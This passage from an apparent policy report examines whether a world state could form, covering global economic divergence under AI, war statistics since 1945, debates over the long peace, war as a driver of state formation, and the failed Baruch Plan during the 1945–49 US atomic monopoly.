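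Afterwards, the gap could stay where it is, close as growth in the leading countries slows, or widen without limit. Poor countries could also start growing faster than rich ones, which would favour reading A. But Coefficient Giving thinks this requires growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free, and in the model the gains come from expensive machines. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, also expect investment to flow to the countries with the best technology, which in their model keeps the United States ahead of China until 2100.

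People in poor countries could try to avoid depending on their own state by moving abroad or buying shares in foreign AI companies. Drago and Laine expect migration to become harder, because rich countries admit foreigners largely for their work. Shares would be hard to afford, because average income in the developing world outside China is only about $4,200 a year. If these routes are closed, people's prosperity will depend more on their country of birth than it does now, and reading A fails for most of the world.

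This would give people in poor countries a good reason to want a world state that shared its income. But they would have very little to bargain with, because the leading countries would no longer need their labour or, perhaps, their goods. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many of them. That would spread the income more widely without a world state. It would also give more governments their own AI income, and judging by the Gulf monarchies, such governments would probably rather stay separate.

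## The record of war since 1945

The argument from peace starts from the claim that states fight each other less than they used to, which was easier to defend five years ago. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose counts most researchers use, recorded 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and four times as many as in 2023. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) lists Russia's war on Ukraine and the fighting between Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Syria. Africanews' *Interethnic conflicts* (2026) adds the fighting between Afghanistan and Pakistan and between Cambodia and Thailand.

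Many of the 65 conflicts were small. UCDP counts a conflict once fighting has killed 25 people in a year, and calls it a war at 1,000 deaths. Thirteen reached that level, the most since 1992.

About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). Fighting that involved a state killed about 153,000 people, according to Rustad's *Conflict Trends* (2026) for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Armed groups and governments killed another 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians, mainly in Sudan, and fights between groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700.

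UCDP has not yet published figures for 2026, but Rustad says the trend has continued with the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February.

### Four things that may have declined

"War has declined" can mean that great powers fight each other less, that states in general fight each other less, that war kills a smaller share of humanity, or that states conquer less territory. Recent wars have weakened some of these claims much more than others.

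Great powers have not fought each other directly since American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The recent wars involving Ukraine and Iran are not exceptions, because NATO countries armed Ukraine but did not send their armies to fight Russia, and Iran is not a great power. A review of the evidence, *Is War in Decline?* (2025), concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945, but that war in general has not necessarily declined.

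Interstate war is a harder case. Mueller (2021), in *War Is on the Rocks*, counted only four interstate wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in thirty years. Russia invaded Ukraine less than eight months later. In *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, Mueller (2024) denied that the decline in interstate war had reversed. He argued that Russia's invasion had gone so badly that it probably strengthened the belief that such wars are stupid. The events of 2025 and 2026, including four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, make his position harder to maintain, though a count of eight conflicts can't be compared with his four wars because UCDP's threshold is much lower. Small clashes between states have clearly become more common, but it is less clear that large wars have.

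The share of humanity that dies in battle is still low by the standards of the twentieth century. It was about 1.9 people in every 100,000 in 2025, compared with about 20 in 1950 and an average of about 120 a year during the Second World War. Wars would have to kill about 1.6 million people a year to match the 1950 rate. But the rate was below 1 in most years of the 2000s, and Rustad finds that more people died in battle in the last five years than in the twenty before them. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal pointed out in 2014 that better medicine accounts for some of the long-run fall. About three American soldiers were wounded for every one killed in earlier wars, compared with about ten in Iraq and Afghanistan.

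The decline of conquest is the part of the record that matters most for a world state, since most large states grew by conquest. In *The Internationalists* (2017), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro credit this decline to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which most states renounced war. By their count, the average state's chance of losing territory to a conqueror fell from 1.33% a year before the pact (once in 75 years) to 0.17% a year after 1948 (once in almost 600 years). Part of this fall comes from the increase in the number of states, because the same number of conquests spread over more states gives a lower rate.

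Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected fuller data and found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, while attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier researchers thought. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large area. Today they more often seize a small, thinly populated area, preferably without a garrison, and gamble that the owner won't fight for it. Altman concludes that states avoid conquests that might lead to war but have much less respect for borders as such. He argues that conquest changed because war declined, rather than the reverse.

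Russia's war against Ukraine is an exception, an old-fashioned war of conquest. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, tried to take Kyiv in 2022, and annexed four more Ukrainian provinces that September.

The UN General Assembly rejected Russia's new annexations in Ukraine by 143 votes to 5. O'Mahoney (2024) observes in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* that other states now often refuse to recognise the results of wars as legal. But refusal didn't return the land, and Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine at the end of 2025. The war on Iran is weaker evidence about conquest, because the attackers did not go to war to annex Iranian territory.

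### Lasting change or luck

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in war. The Chicago Council summarises his explanation as the rise of democracy, trade and a general belief that war is illegitimate. In a later essay, Pinker (2012) granted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, but called the "Long Peace" since 1945 "a genuine trend".

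Luck is hard to rule out because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths. The median interstate war since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. When wars vary this much in size, decades can pass without a very large one even if the danger never changes.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether this could explain the long peace. He used the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 in the Correlates of War data, a standard list, and called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

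He then simulated histories in which the odds of a war being large never changed. Each history kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the real ones, so a war that began in 1982 could be as deadly as the Second World War. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years with no more than five large wars. A quiet period like the one after 1940 is therefore quite likely to occur by chance somewhere in such a record.

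The result depends a good deal on asking how likely the quiet period was to come "somewhere" rather than after 1945 in particular. If a quarter of all wars are large, we would expect nine or ten large ones among the 38 listed since 1946. The chance of five or fewer is only about 6%. That looks like much stronger evidence of a change, but it overstates the case because people chose 1945 as the starting point knowing that the deadliest war on record had just ended.

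Clauset also simulated future wars and found that if large wars continued at the postwar rate, it would take about 100 years from 2003 to confidently rule out chance as the explanation for that rate. Even with no large wars at all, that date would come only a few decades sooner. In an interview with Nautilus, he put the wait at 100 to 140 years. The war in Ukraine is large by his definition, but it fits the postwar pattern, since one large war every 12.8 years would mean one or two since 2003. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any given century is 43%.

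In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested several measures of war for a long-term decline and found none. Excluding the world wars, the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). Escalation worried him most. In Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019), he says that small wars are as likely to grow into huge ones as they ever were, and puts the chance that a war will kill more than 1% of humanity in battle in the next century at about 13%.

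Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people, and found no trend in how often the large ones occurred. They also estimated that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the worst possible wars have probably not happened yet. But their list mixes wars between states with civil wars and the mass killings of Stalin and Mao, so it provides little evidence about interstate war.

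Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes instead of focusing on the largest, and estimated the date of any change from the data. They found a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely in 1950. *Pi-Change* (2026) also lends some support to a long peace, although its method assumed from the start that 1914 and 1939 were likely turning points.

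The disagreement is partly about whether to divide deaths by population, which makes a decline more apparent. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, do this because they want to know how likely a random person is to die in battle. Clauset objects that this in effect assumes a war in Yemen becomes bloodier when Canada's population grows. Both positions are reasonable, and Clauset accepts that any one person's risk has fallen.

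A government deciding whether it still needs an army has to judge how likely it is to be attacked. If it takes another century to tell a lasting peace from a run of luck, a cautious government will keep its army in the meantime. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise their spending on defence and security to 5% of GDP by 2035.

### What peace does to the case for merging

If the decline in war is real and lasts, people who feel safe will have less reason to resist a merger, because defence is one of the main reasons for wanting a state of their own. Wendt also thinks a world state can form only once states stop seeing each other as physical threats. France and Germany would hardly have shared a currency while each expected the other to invade.

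But people who feel safe also have less need of a large state, as in the country-size model. Regions with a long peace give some idea of which effect is stronger. The Nordic countries have not fought each other since 1814. In that time Norway left its union with Sweden, Iceland left Denmark, and no countries merged. South American countries have hardly fought each other since the 1940s, and none have merged either.

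Karl Deutsch and colleagues studied cases like these in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), comparing states that had merged with states that stayed independent but stopped preparing to fight each other. They found the second arrangement easier both to achieve and to maintain. If that is right, peace is more often a substitute for a common government than a step towards one.

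### How war enlarged states

Around AD 1000, Europe was divided into thousands of lordships, towns and church estates that had the right to defend themselves by force. Van Creveld (2000) describes in *Through a Glass, Darkly* how the larger ones absorbed the smaller. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

Tilly's explanation, from 1975, was that "war made the state, and the state made war". A ruler needed an army to survive, and taxes to pay for it. To collect taxes he needed officials, and he had to disarm the local lords who might stop them. This left him with more money and a larger army, which he could use against his neighbours. Rulers who failed to do the same lost their land to those who succeeded. Henry VIII, for example, roughly tripled his income by confiscating church property, and van Creveld calls him the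 first English king to be richer than all his lords put together.

Peter Turchin and colleagues simulated this kind of competition in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares about 100 kilometres across and put a small farming community in each square suitable for agriculture. Communities could acquire institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate, but these took resources to maintain and tended to disappear. War preserved them because states with more of these institutions won more often, annexed the losers and sometimes imposed their own institutions. War was most intense near the Eurasian steppe, where cavalry developed, and intensified elsewhere as military technology spread.

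The model simulated the period from 1500 BC to AD 1500, and its results explained about 65% of the variation in maps of where large states really existed. That is impressive for such a simple model, but it doesn't prove that war was the cause, because anything else that spread outwards from the same places would produce a similar map.

A later test, *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022) by Turchin and colleagues, dealt with this better. It used Seshat, a database of past societies, to compare 17 possible causes of the growth of societies, including religion, class conflict and the need for public works, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best explanation combined more productive agriculture with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. So war seems to have mattered a lot, but only where farmers could feed a large state. However, military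 technology is an indirect measure of how much fighting there was.

Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues directly tested Tilly's claim about territory in *War Did Make States* (2023). They matched maps of European state borders between 1490 and 1790 with records of wars, and examined Europe as a whole, individual states and pairs of states. At all three levels, war played a crucial part in the expansion of states. Growth through war also predicted further growth, as we would expect if conquered land paid for the next conquest.

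Scott Abramson had reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017). He studied the borders of European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that small states remained common throughout and did especially well where towns were rich. The two findings are compatible, because war can explain how France grew without explaining why Europe still had hundreds of small states in 1790. Wealth let some of those states buy protection.

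On this evidence, lasting peace would remove the main force that has enlarged states. But a return to war might not enlarge them again, because the winners of wars since 1945 have rarely gained territory. For example, India defeated Pakistan in 1971 but did not annex East Pakistan, which became the independent state of Bangladesh.

### Peace between armed powers

Nuclear weapons are one reason victory no longer leads to larger states. Van Creveld points out that a country used to make itself safe by defeating its enemy. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, a more complete victory is more dangerous, because a government about to lose everything has little reason to hold back. He may exaggerate how far this prevents fighting, since India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought in 1999 and 2025. But neither country came close to trying to conquer the other in those wars.

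If the peace between great powers rests on deterrence, it depends on each of them keeping its own weapons and the power to decide when to use them. To form a world state, they would have to give up both. Seventy years of peace under deterrence therefore need not bring two countries any closer to merging.

Merging all states into one would not end war, since people inside a state can fight each other too. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, count 38 interstate wars since 1946, with an average of about 93,000 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, with an average of about 21,000. These averages imply that civil wars killed more soldiers and fighters in total, about 4 million compared with 3.5 million.

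They also compared how deadly each conflict was from one year to the next. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, while interstate wars remained at risk of escalating further. This would favour a world state if its wars behaved like today's civil wars. But a rebellion by a whole continent with its own factories and former national army might behave more like a war between states.

### Will AI make states more willing to fight?

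Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to fight a war and pay for it will hesitate to start one. Machines that do the fighting weaken that restraint. They also let a strong country do great damage quickly. In the war on Iran, an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, which press reports citing American officials attribute to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. We can't tell from this whether the United States would have stayed out of the war without such systems.

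In Ukraine, technology has made conquest harder. Cheap drones, some of which use AI to stay on target when jamming cuts off the pilot, attack almost anything that moves near the front. Russia gained less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, and the war killed at least 94,700 people that year.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives a way to think about these effects together. War is wasteful, so there is nearly always a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1. If a country thinks it would win with probability p, and fighting would cost it c, it will accept any deal that gives it at least

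p − c

Now suppose both are too optimistic, and each thinks it has a 55% chance of winning. If fighting brings each side losses of 0.1, each will settle for 0.45. Those demands add up to 0.9, so a deal is possible. If drones and software reduce the losses to 0.02, each wants at least 0.53. The demands then add up to 1.06, so the same misjudgement rules out a deal.

AI could also reduce the misjudgements. Lebow (2025) finds in *Why Nations Still Fight* that states that start wars usually lose or fail to get what they wanted, so many governments would have done better with an adviser that gave them an honest estimate of their chances. But an adviser can't assess what the other side has hidden, and software is easier to hide than tanks. A government that revealed its best cyberweapon to prove its strength would help its rival defend against that weapon.

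Rapid progress in AI creates another reason to fight, even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of winning today but expects that to fall to 20% next year because its rival is building much better AI. If the prize is worth 1 and fighting would lose each side 0.1, attacking now is worth 0.4. If the country waits, the rival will never have to concede more than 0.3, because it would do just as well by fighting. The rival can promise more now, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. To prevent the attack, it would have to give up something now that it couldn't take back, or accept limits on its AI that others could check.

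Nuclear weapons make this kind of attack much less attractive because they raise its cost far above 0.1. AI would undermine that protection if it could find missile submarines and mobile launchers reliably enough for a first strike to destroy them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will respond with sabotage, short of war, if a rival's AI project seems about to give that rival control over everyone else.

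So far, AI seems to have made it easier for strong countries to attack weak ones from a distance, but not to take and hold territory. The danger of a preventive war depends on how large a lead governments expect AI to give. If they expect a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, they could lose their independence by waiting, and they might accept risks that no border dispute would justify.

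## The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949: a monopoly that did not produce a world state

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one for the next four years. American factories made roughly half of the world's industrial goods, while the country's main rival, the Soviet Union, had just lost about 27 million people in the war. No state since then has come closer to a decisive strategic advantage. The American government could have tried to use its lead to create a world state by force, but it never seriously did. It offered once to give up its lead in return for some form of world government, and that offer failed within a year.

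### A small and secret arsenal

The monopoly was weaker than it looked because the United States had very few bombs. The official counts in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The last column gives higher figures from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Explosive power (megatons of TNT) | Bombs, higher estimate |
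|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Even the official count may overstate the arsenal's strength. When civilians took over the arsenal from the army in early 1947, it probably contained parts for only seven bombs, and none was ready to use.

The fifty atomic bombs the United States had in 1948 could not have defeated a country as large as the Soviet Union. American analysts estimated after the war that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken about 2,100 tons. On that basis, the fifty bombs were equivalent to about 105,000 tons, or 4% of what the Allies had dropped on Europe, and Germany had kept fighting until armies occupied it. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet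 cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or its army to stop advancing.

Few people knew any of this. Brien McMahon, the senator who wrote the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that he did not know whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Secrecy made bluffing easier, but it also meant that most people who called for threats did not know which ones the United States could carry out.

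### Calls to use the monopoly

General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy an unfriendly state's atomic plants before they became a threat. Winston Churchill argued in October 1948 that the West should press its demands on Moscow while it alone had the bomb.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the monopoly to create a world government. Between 1945 and 1948 he mostly argued for an ultimatum, in which the United States would press Stalin to join an international authority and be ready to fight if he refused, though Russell expected Stalin to give in. In 1959 Russell told the BBC that he had held this view and did not regret it. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, summarises his position a little too bluntly as a call to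 wage war on the Soviet Union, because he thought a world government immediately necessary and saw no other way to get one.

The Berlin blockade is some evidence of how Stalin responded to pressure. In June 1948 he cut the roads and railways to West Berlin, although only the Americans had the bomb. President Truman sent sixty B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry atomic weapons. The monopoly may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting down the planes that supplied the city, but Stalin kept up the blockade for almost a year.

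### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is probably the most important reason the American monopoly did not produce a world state, but a larger arsenal would not have solved the problem of how to control the Soviet Union after defeating it. About 400,000 American troops occupied Japan, a country of 72 million people whose emperor had told them to cooperate. At the same ratio, occupying the Soviet Union would have taken nearly a million. The American armed forces had shrunk from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and voters supported the reduction. In January 1946, thousands of soldiers in Manila demonstrated to be sent home.

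Values mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. NSC-68, a strategy paper Truman's advisers gave him in 1950, said that many Americans would find a surprise attack on the Soviet Union repugnant. When his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly that summer in favour of starting a war to compel peace, the administration disowned him. But NSC-68 also warned that an attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, so Truman did not have to give up a workable plan for his principles. Better evidence that values mattered comes from just after the monopoly ended. By the end of 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, and American troops were losing ground to China in Korea. Truman still did not use the bomb, though he may also have feared that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe in reply.

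Officials also disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves talked of up to twenty years. In 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Bush and Conant's estimate left too little time to build a large arsenal, while officials who accepted the CIA's had no reason to hurry.

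The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had helped by passing it the American plutonium design, but the work still took years because the Soviets had to find uranium and build reactors. The Americans did not know where most of the Soviet nuclear plants were, so they could not have bombed them with any confidence.

Morgenthau thought a world conqueror would need a monopoly on transport and communications as well as nuclear weapons. The United States had a monopoly only on the weapons, and it lost that monopoly before it had enough of them to devastate the Soviet Union.

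### An offer to share control

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. The State Department asked five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, to work out an American position. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that many proposals of the time began with the dual nature of atomic energy. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector who visits a national plant has to guess what its owners intend.

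The consultants therefore doubted that inspection would be enough. They wanted an international agency to own the dangerous parts of the industry, starting with the mines. In a chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they proposed that the agency own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and keep searching for new ones. This would make inspection easier, because any mine or enrichment plant that did not belong to the agency would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The consultants admitted that their plan would speed up the end of the American monopoly, but they thought the monopoly would "inevitably disappear" anyway.

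Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him feel sick. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the report. An International Atomic Development Authority would control the raw materials, manage all dangerous plants, license harmless ones, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. It would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Baruch estimated that a country would need several years to make a bomb from nothing, but might need only twelve months if it seized an Authority plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would therefore have given other countries about a year's warning.

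His main addition was a set of fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant. He suggested that individuals could be liable, as at Nuremberg, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council would have been able to veto a penalty. The plan would have been a step towards a world state in one part of national defence, since a common authority would have had the final say over the most powerful weapons. But countries would have kept their armies, and the Authority would have had to rely on those armies to punish anyone.

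The order of events was roughly this:

1. Governments would agree on a charter that set out the Authority's powers.
2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
3. It would take over the dangerous plants, and the United States would release more information at each stage.
4. Once the whole system worked and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over the remaining know-how.

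### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). Gromyko put disarmament before control, the reverse of Baruch's order.

Each order would have exposed one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its own programme and let foreigners map its mines while the Americans still had their bombs and could leave the agreement at any stage. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed without any reliable way to check that the Soviets were not building a bomb in secret. The Americans were sending their soldiers home and saw the bomb as their protection against the Soviet army in Europe, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office.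 Los Alamos National Laboratory says Truman refused to give up the weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not make its own.

The bombs were perhaps a smaller part of the problem than the capacity to make them. The United States had nine at the end of 1946 and had made seven of them that year, so it could have replaced them all in little more than a year. A ban on bombs would have left the country its plants and experienced engineers, which would have been much harder for the Soviet Union to match.

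The public quarrel was mostly about the veto. Delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called his veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Nuremberg.media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), which is sympathetic to Moscow, objects that inspectors would have answered to a majority vote outside the Security Council. That was a reasonable worry for a country that usually lost such votes. The commission adopted the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

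Removing the veto would have changed less than either side implied, because punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant a world war whatever the voting rules were.

A better order of steps would probably not have saved the plan either. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* claims that the people who drafted the plan secretly intended it to fail, so that both countries could go on building bombs. That may be true of some of the people around Baruch, but it's hard to believe of Oppenheimer and Lilienthal.

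### One world or none

Thomas Hobbes thought that states needed a common ruler less than individuals did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that even warring states protect their subjects' work, so most people can live tolerably without a world government. The atomic bomb made this argument much less convincing, because an army could no longer be sure of keeping an enemy away from the cities behind it.

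The American writer James Burnham drew the most extreme conclusion. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947) he predicted that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire that alone controlled them, and he wanted the United States to build that empire. Around 1960 Niebuhr and Morgenthau concluded that these weapons made a world state logically necessary, but *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* points out that neither could explain how to create one when the two superpowers would never agree to it.

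So far Burnham has been wrong. Nearly eighty years have passed without a world empire or a nuclear war. As with the long peace in general, this could be luck. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, we would have had a 46% chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since the first Soviet test, but less than a 1% chance of avoiding one for 500 years. Deterrence may well fail one day, but it does not follow that a world state will form before or after that.

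Daniel Deudney accepts that nuclear weapons have made separate national defence inadequate, but he doesn't want to hand them all to one government. He wants states to restrain each other instead. They would keep fewer weapons ready to fire, store the components separately, slow down every step towards using them, and require several independent authorities to agree before any could be used. For example, a country might store its warheads hundreds of kilometres from its missiles, under the watch of foreign inspectors. This would prevent surprise attacks without giving anyone a monopoly of force. In *Bounding Power* (2007) Deudney models the arrangement on the early American republic, whose founders divided power because they feared both war between the states and a strong central government.

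Nuclear history partly supports him. The American stockpile fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in 2023, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Treaties with Moscow, which no central authority enforced, account for part of the fall. But the remaining weapons could still destroy both countries, and the last treaty that limited them expired in February 2026. States can agree to mutual restraint more easily than to a world state because they can withdraw from it, but this also means it may not last.

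### Wendt's five stages

Alexander Wendt thinks any arrangement short of a world state will eventually fail. His 2003 paper sets out five stages, and a weakness in each of the first four pushes states towards the next.

| Stage | How states treat each other | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | The strong conquer the weak, who later revolt, or equals wear each other out and accept each other |
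| Society of states | As legitimate rivals who may still fight limited wars | Weapons make war costlier, and people do not want to die in it |
| World society | As neighbours who settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | As allies who all defend each other | Any member can leave, rearm or change its mind |
| World state | As members under one authority over the use of force | Wendt expects it to last |

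These are logical steps more than a timetable. Wendt says states can skip stages or fall back for a while. He compares the process to a puppy growing into a dog, which happens unless something kills the puppy.

In Wendt's theory, destructive weapons make it more dangerous for states to stay separate, and the struggle to be recognised as equals gives them a shared identity. That struggle also makes conquest an unreliable shortcut to a world state, because a conqueror who denies people equal standing has to keep devoting resources to holding them down. Wendt adds, following Hegel, that such a ruler gets little satisfaction from respect he has forced from people he looks down on. Had the Axis powers conquered the world, he argues, their subjects would eventually have either broken away or won recognition as equals. The same would apply to an American empire founded on the bomb.

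The step from collective security to a world state is the hardest. Wendt argues that even when states already defend each other, people will keep pressing for rights that a common authority can enforce, because a right that depends on someone else's goodwill is not secure. Weak states have the most to gain and great powers the least, but he expects the great powers to give way as destructive weapons spread to smaller states and groups that can threaten them. His example is North Korea.

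That example has not supported his argument. North Korea has tested six nuclear bombs since 2006, and no great power has responded by accepting a higher authority over its own forces. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants. A powerful country that feels threatened by the spread of weapons can try to stop it and give up less sovereignty than it would by accepting such an authority.

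Wendt answers Kant's three doubts about a world state. Kant doubted that a government could enforce its authority over the whole Earth, but Wendt thinks technology has solved that problem. He argues that the struggle for recognition would lead states to give up their sovereignty, which Kant doubted they would do. Kant also feared despotism, and Wendt replies that a despotic world state would not last because it would deny people recognition. Wendt admits that individual voters would have little influence on a government of the whole Earth, but large democracies already live with this. He thinks the present system is worse, since the United States does not have to answer to Iraqis at all when it kills civilians in Iraq.

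The reply about despotism is reassuring only about the long run, since Wendt himself says that unequal regimes have survived for long periods. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* borrows a different answer from Deudney, that a world government would have no foreign enemies to justify conscription and martial law. But such a government could still try to justify them by claiming to face traitors and rebels.

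In his 2015 talk, Wendt repeated his guess of 100 to 200 years and again said that nothing depended on it.

Shannon objected that Wendt both ignores human choice and relies on it, because the theory works only if people struggle for recognition, yet the result is the same whatever they decide. Shannon thought a world state was possible and wanted scholars to study the conditions that would make one more or less likely. Wendt replied, according to the abstract he and Shannon share, that thinking about an end point makes people more aware of how their daily actions help or hinder it, and gives them hope that humanity can decide its fate collectively. This shows why choices might affect how quickly a world state forms and by what route, but it doesn't show that one is inevitable.

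A more serious difficulty is in Wendt's footnotes, where he concedes that an asteroid, a plague or ecological collapse could stop the process, and treats these as shocks from outside. Nuclear war would not be an outside shock, because the arms races that he expects to push states together would also be its cause. He suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war could help to unite people, but a larger war might leave no survivors.

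### Several roads to world governance, and the oceans in the way

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) think the risk of extinction will fall after the next few centuries, because several schools of international relations predict some kind of system that settles disputes between countries, makes war between them unlikely and helps them cooperate.

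They find routes to such a system in three schools:

- Realists explain what states do by their need for security. Burnham and Deudney belong here, with nuclear weapons as the driving force.
- Constructivists such as Wendt emphasize ideas and identity.
- Liberals expect trade to make war too expensive, international bodies to become too useful to abandon, and democracies to spread and leave each other in peace.

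World trade grew from about 25% of GDP in 1972 to 63% in 2022. If it continues to grow, Jebari and Adler expect the system to emerge within centuries rather than millennia.

The agreement between the three schools is less impressive because they predict different things. Burnham wanted an empire, Deudney wants to prevent one, and the liberal route leads to something like a worldwide European Union, whose members keep their own armies. These differences may not matter much for reducing the risk of extinction, as Jebari and Adler argue, but they matter a great deal for whether a world state will form. If the country-size model is right, the trade figures are evidence against one forming.

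John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, rejects all these routes. He regards international bodies as tools of the states that run them, so no state that values its independence will submit to one. He thinks conquest would fail too, because of the "stopping power of water". A country can dominate its own region, but it can't carry a large enough army across an ocean to defeat another great power at home.

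Jebari and Adler leave the first objection to others and answer the second. They argue that Britain, which came closest to ruling the world, could not impose its will on distant great powers, but that countries now have nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberweapons, and a future power will have more. They are right that oceans protect countries less than they once did, but most of the weapons they list are more useful for destroying things across an ocean than for governing people there. The United States could reach Afghanistan easily in 2001 but lost control of it twenty years later.

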